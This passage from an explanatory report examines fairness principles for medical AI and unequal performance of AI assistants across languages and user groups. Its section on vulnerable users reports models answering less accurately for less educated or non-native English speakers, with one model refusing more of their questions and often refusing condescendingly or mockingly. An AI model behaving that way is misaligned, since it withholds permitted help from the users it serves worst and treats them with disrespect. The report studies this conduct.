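Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine is better than relying on either formula. Both are substances in the blood that reflect how well the kidneys work. Inker and colleagues found that race-free formulas using both were more accurate than those using creatinine alone, with smaller differences between Black and other patients. The extra test costs money, but it adds information about each patient. A hospital could reserve it for patients near a threshold, such as those about to qualify for a transplant or lose a drug.

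### Which principle fits the three cases?

Every principle gives the wrong answer in at least one case if it was right to keep oximeters in use while demanding better ones, to release skin cancer AI with a human check for dark-skinned patients, and to drop the race term from the kidney formula. The rule that no group should end up below its baseline works well for oximeters and skin cancer AI, but in the kidney case it protects an advantage that one group had at another's expense. A minimum standard for every group would have kept the old kidney formula in use, because at least 85% of its estimates were reasonably accurate in both groups.

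| Principle | Oximeters | Skin cancer AI | Kidney formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the gap as small as possible | Wrong: favours withdrawing them | Wrong: counts against DermaSensor, though it found more melanomas in dark skin than doctors did | Unclear: one gap shrank and another grew |
| Do the most good in total | Keeps them, but gives little reason to fix them for a minority | Releases it, but may drop the human check as poor value | Wrong: keeps the race term, which was slightly more accurate overall |
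| Give priority to the worse off | Right | Right | Right to drop the term, but may push Black patients further up the list than their kidneys justify |
| Set a minimum for every group | Right, if the minimum isn't an average across groups | Wrong: a 90% minimum would block DermaSensor, which found ten of 12 melanomas in dark skin | Wrong: sees no problem with the old formula |
| Leave no group below its baseline | Keeps them, but doesn't require better ones | Right | Wrong: forbids the change |
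| Treat everyone by the same rule | Wrong: one cut-off misses more Black patients | Wrong: forbids the extra check | Right |

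## Which rule should general-purpose AI assistants follow?

The oximeter, the skin cancer tools and the kidney formula each do one job, usually with a professional involved. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers almost any question from almost anyone, and often nobody else sees the answer. The company that runs it seldom knows whether the person asking about a rash has dark skin, left school at 14 or lives a day's journey from a doctor. The company does know what language they write in, and much of the evidence on unequal performance compares languages.

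### How much worse are medical answers in Swahili or Zulu?

General-purpose assistants run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, much of it in English. Researchers call languages with little digital text low-resource languages. *HealMed* (2026) measured how well models answer medical questions in nine languages. The team used software to translate 1,000 questions from existing English tests into eight other languages, and two bilingual medical experts then checked each translation.

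On the questions with fixed answers, the five commercial models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 1.9 and 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more digital text. Most of the other nine models, which anyone can download, lost much more. Qwen2.5 lost 26.8 points, and the three models that specialise in medicine lost between 13.6 and 20.8. Across all 14 models, average accuracy was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

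The choice of model could matter more than the language. All five commercial models did better in Thai, Swahili and Zulu (79% to 84%) than Qwen2.5 did in the six better-supported languages (about 74%). The downloadable models date from 2025 or earlier, so their age explains some of the difference. But a charity that builds a free health app on an old model could give Zulu speakers far worse answers than a current commercial model would.

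For the best models, the gap between languages is now about the same size as the uncertainty in measuring it. When the HealMed experts corrected the machine translations, scores moved up or down by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu and 4.9 in Thai. Many tests skip that step or rely on translation. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 recent multilingual tests and found that 56% of the language versions of their datasets were translations. Errors in such tests can make a gap look too big. In the first results of *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 lost 17.6% in French on a task that models solved almost perfectly in English. A drop that large is hard to believe for a language with so much text online, and the paper attributes much of the apparent language gap to translation errors and details of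 the evaluation.

Tests can also make a gap look too small. According to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models mostly reason in English whatever language the question is in. A model that gets better at reasoning can therefore score higher on a multilingual test without handling the language any better. This may be why OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was the only model tested in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) that had no overall language gap. To diagnose a patient, a model has to understand how she describes her symptoms as well as reason about them.

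### Worse answers for some people who write in English

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a short description of the user. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native English speakers. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a description. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time.

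Newer models have replaced all three, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot like this. But an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have similar details about its users. This gap has a different cause from the one in Zulu, because the model gave other users the right answer. Fixing it makes no one worse off, so a developer has no good reason to tolerate it.

### What would people do without the assistant?

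In much of the world, the alternative to an AI system is a health worker with little training, or nobody. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Five models and local doctors and nurses answered the questions, and experts scored the answers to about 500 of them on a five-point scale.

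All five models beat the clinicians in English, and Google's Gemini-2 beat the doctors by an average of 0.83 points. In Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, four of the models scored 0.15 points lower on average but still beat the clinicians. With those models, patients who speak Kinyarwanda are in Case 1, with a gap much smaller than the gain. The fifth model, Meditron-70B, specialises in medicine, but its answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable, so with that model the same patients are in Case 3.

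These scores probably overstate the models' performance. The experts seemed to prefer long, well-organised answers to the clinicians' short ones. Nurses had also removed unclear questions and corrected the transcripts, which wouldn't happen in ordinary use.

Studies in Kenyan clinics suggest that fewer clinical errors don't always lead to healthier patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by doctors who read the notes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial with 9,691 patients in the same network of clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between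 clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but that could have been chance. The trial found no sign that the AI had harmed anyone.

Neither study shows what happens to people who can't see a clinician at all. They may have more to gain from an assistant, but nobody would correct its mistakes. Some services already offer limited access to clinicians alongside AI. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) describes a Kenyan text-message service for pregnant women that receives 15,000 questions a day. Nurses used to answer them one by one. AI now helps to interpret and prioritise the messages, and flags women who may need immediate care.

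### When can a warning replace withholding?

Unlike the patients in group B, people who use an assistant in the same language can have different baselines. Suppose 1,000 Zulu speakers each have a symptom and must decide whether to travel to a hospital. A nurse lives near 300 of them and gives the right advice 80% of the time. The other 700 must judge for themselves and are right half the time. Without an assistant, 590 people make the right decision. The table shows how many would do so with assistants of different accuracy.

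| Assistant is right | No assistant | Everyone follows the assistant | Only people without a nurse follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of the time | 590 | 650 | 695 |
| 55% of the time | 590 | 550 | 625 |
| 45% of the time | 590 | 450 | 555 |

At 65% accuracy, offering the assistant helps even if everyone with a nurse stops asking her. At 55%, it helps only if fewer than about 47% of them do. A warning helps a lot in this case, because people know whether they have a nurse and the developer doesn't. At 45%, nobody should use the assistant for this decision, and the developer should block that use in Zulu.

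Selective deployment would mean refusing to answer Zulu speakers, so the 700 people with no nurse would lose the assistant for health questions and for everything else they use it for. A model that gives poor advice about symptoms in Zulu might still write a good letter to a landlord. The developer can instead restrict only one use in one language, for instance by answering questions about drug doses in Zulu with the number of a health line.

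A warning has to be specific to be useful. If an assistant just says in every language that it can make mistakes, Zulu speakers can't tell whether they should rely on it less than English speakers do. The developer would have to test the assistant on medical questions written by Zulu speakers and publish the results in Zulu, next to those for a local nurse.

Even a good warning describes only average performance, so users still have to judge each answer. Some errors are easy to notice. In the HealMed test of longer answers from ten models, 31% of the answers to Zulu questions were in the wrong language or mixed languages. Unsafe advice is harder to spot, and 22.5% of the Zulu answers scored badly on safety. As models become more fluent, users may no longer see the clumsy wording that now makes them cautious.

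Training doesn't solve this problem. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious kind of alert. The panel rated 92% of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but thought only 28% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified. In at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinician hadn't fully followed the advice. So people can also trust an assistant too little, and a warning that makes them more suspicious could do harm.

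Disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for withholding when a use is dangerous, the assistant does worse than what people would otherwise rely on, and people can't recognise its mistakes. It is also a poor substitute when the person at risk isn't the one who reads the warning, such as a baby whose father asks the assistant about a dose.

### Choosing a rule without knowing who you will be

Someone has to decide how far an assistant should favour the people it serves worst. The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He thought they would put the worst-off first, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the overall benefit.

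Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in five online studies with 2,508 people, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The participant chose one of two rules for an AI assistant: collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players with dense fields, or help the players with the sparsest fields. Some participants knew which field they had, and others chose before finding out.

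In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the rule that helps the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of choosing that rule were 2.6 times as high. (If half of the people who knew their field had chosen it, 72% of those who didn't would have.) In the remaining study, which labeled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, the difference could have been due to chance.

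Participants then got a new field at random and said which rule they would choose for another round. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field and would lose by repeating their choice. In the second study, 66% of these participants who had first chosen without knowing their field repeated that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known.

The game is more like a developer's decision about where to direct its effort than its decision about whether to release a system. The AI had limited time, so helping one player meant not helping another. An assistant that answers an English speaker takes nothing from a Zulu speaker, but the developer could have spent some of its English budget on Zulu. The results therefore give some support to the priority view as a guide to what developers should improve next. No player lost trees because of the AI, whereas group B loses detections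 in Case 3, and neither rule involved levelling down.

### Do people prefer levelling down?

Many people choose levelling down when health surveys offer it. Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2009), in *Is more health always better?*, describe interviews conducted in Spain in 1999, which they analysed in 2004. Interviewers said that a richer group lived to 75 on average and a poorer group to 70. Respondents chose between a health programme that would add two years to both groups' lives and one that would add two years for the poorer group only. Most (57%) preferred the second, though it would do no more for the poorer group than the first.

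Critics suspected that the questionnaire had produced this result, so Abásolo and Tsuchiya ran a revised version. This time, 50.5% chose 1.5 extra years for the poorer group and none for the richer group over two extra years for both. Like withholding the detector in Case 1, that choice leaves both groups worse off.

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, used a different questionnaire, which asked people to choose between two health programmes. Programme A gave the richest fifth of the population seven more healthy years and the poorest fifth three. Programme B gave the richest fifth three more, and the poorest fifth a number that fell from eight to two over seven questions. People who still chose B when it gave the poorest only three years, the same as A, were levelling down. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public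 preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, repeated the survey with Americans.

| Survey | People analysed | Share who chose levelling down |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1999 | 973 | 57% |
| Spain, 2004 | 327 | 50.5% (with both groups worse off) |
| England, Robson and colleagues | 244 | 27% |
| United States, 2023 | 440 | 40.9% |

The American figure may be too high because some people may have clicked the same option every time without reading. They would count as committed egalitarians or as the opposite. Of the 440 people, 154 chose Programme B all seven times and 132 chose Programme A all seven times. Shimamoto and colleagues removed the fastest 5% of respondents, but that may not have caught everyone who didn't read the questions. They also left out 525 people whose answers were inconsistent.

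Some people may not notice what they are giving up. Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, gave a similar questionnaire to 29 people in York, then showed them a video in which characters argued for different answers. Before the video, 22 gave strictly egalitarian answers, a category that also included people who cared only about the poorest group's health. Afterwards, six did. The video may have pushed people towards its own compromise view. The English and American surveys also used videos, but many of their respondents still chose levelling down.

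People may also be reacting to something other than the gap in health. In another part of the 2004 Spanish survey, both groups started with the same life expectancy. About 80% preferred one extra year for each group to two for the rich and none for the poor, but only 53% preferred the equal split to two for the poor and none for the rich. Some respondents presumably wanted to make up for poverty, which the deontic view can explain better than the telic view. That matters for a performance gap because the group a system serves worse isn't always the poorer one.

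A more common answer in England was to give up some total health for equality without levelling down. The median respondent's answers imply that a year of health for the poorest fifth is worth about seven years for the richest fifth. If group B were less healthy than group A by the same margin, a weight of seven would be too low to justify withholding the detector in Case 3, but high enough to justify a two-year delay in Case 1 if the developer would otherwise never close the gap.

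### Should these choices bind developers?

A company that chooses a rule by itself imposes its own values on all its users, so it has a reason to ask them which rule they prefer. But answers that change with a three-minute video or a missing label are a weak basis for a binding rule. Weidinger and colleagues also acknowledge that experiments can't settle a moral question. They recruited people living in the UK for at least their first three studies, and people in other countries might choose differently.

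Philosophers also dispute whether Rawls's principles apply to companies. He meant them for the basic structure of society. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some philosophers include in that structure only institutions that can coerce people by law, while others look at how deeply an institution affects people's lives. On the second view, a company whose assistant is many people's main source of medical advice might well count. Even if Rawls's principles did apply, they would allow unequal performance if it worked to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

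Public preferences are most useful when a developer has to divide a limited budget, because someone must lose out and the public's view of who should get priority is relevant. They are a much weaker reason to keep an assistant from people who want it. Even if half of people in Spain would give up health gains for both groups, they have no right to refuse those gains on behalf of a sick person with no doctor.

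Developers' published rules mostly concern how a model should behave, not how well it must work for different groups. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh. Those values are relevant to the condescending refusals, but the constitution sets no limit on the gap between English and Zulu and no deadline for closing it. Anthropic's technical documentation has listed its models' scores in other languages as a percentage of their English scores. Programmers read those pages, but a Yoruba speaker asking about her child's fever probably won't, and the scores don't show how the model compares with the nearest nurse.
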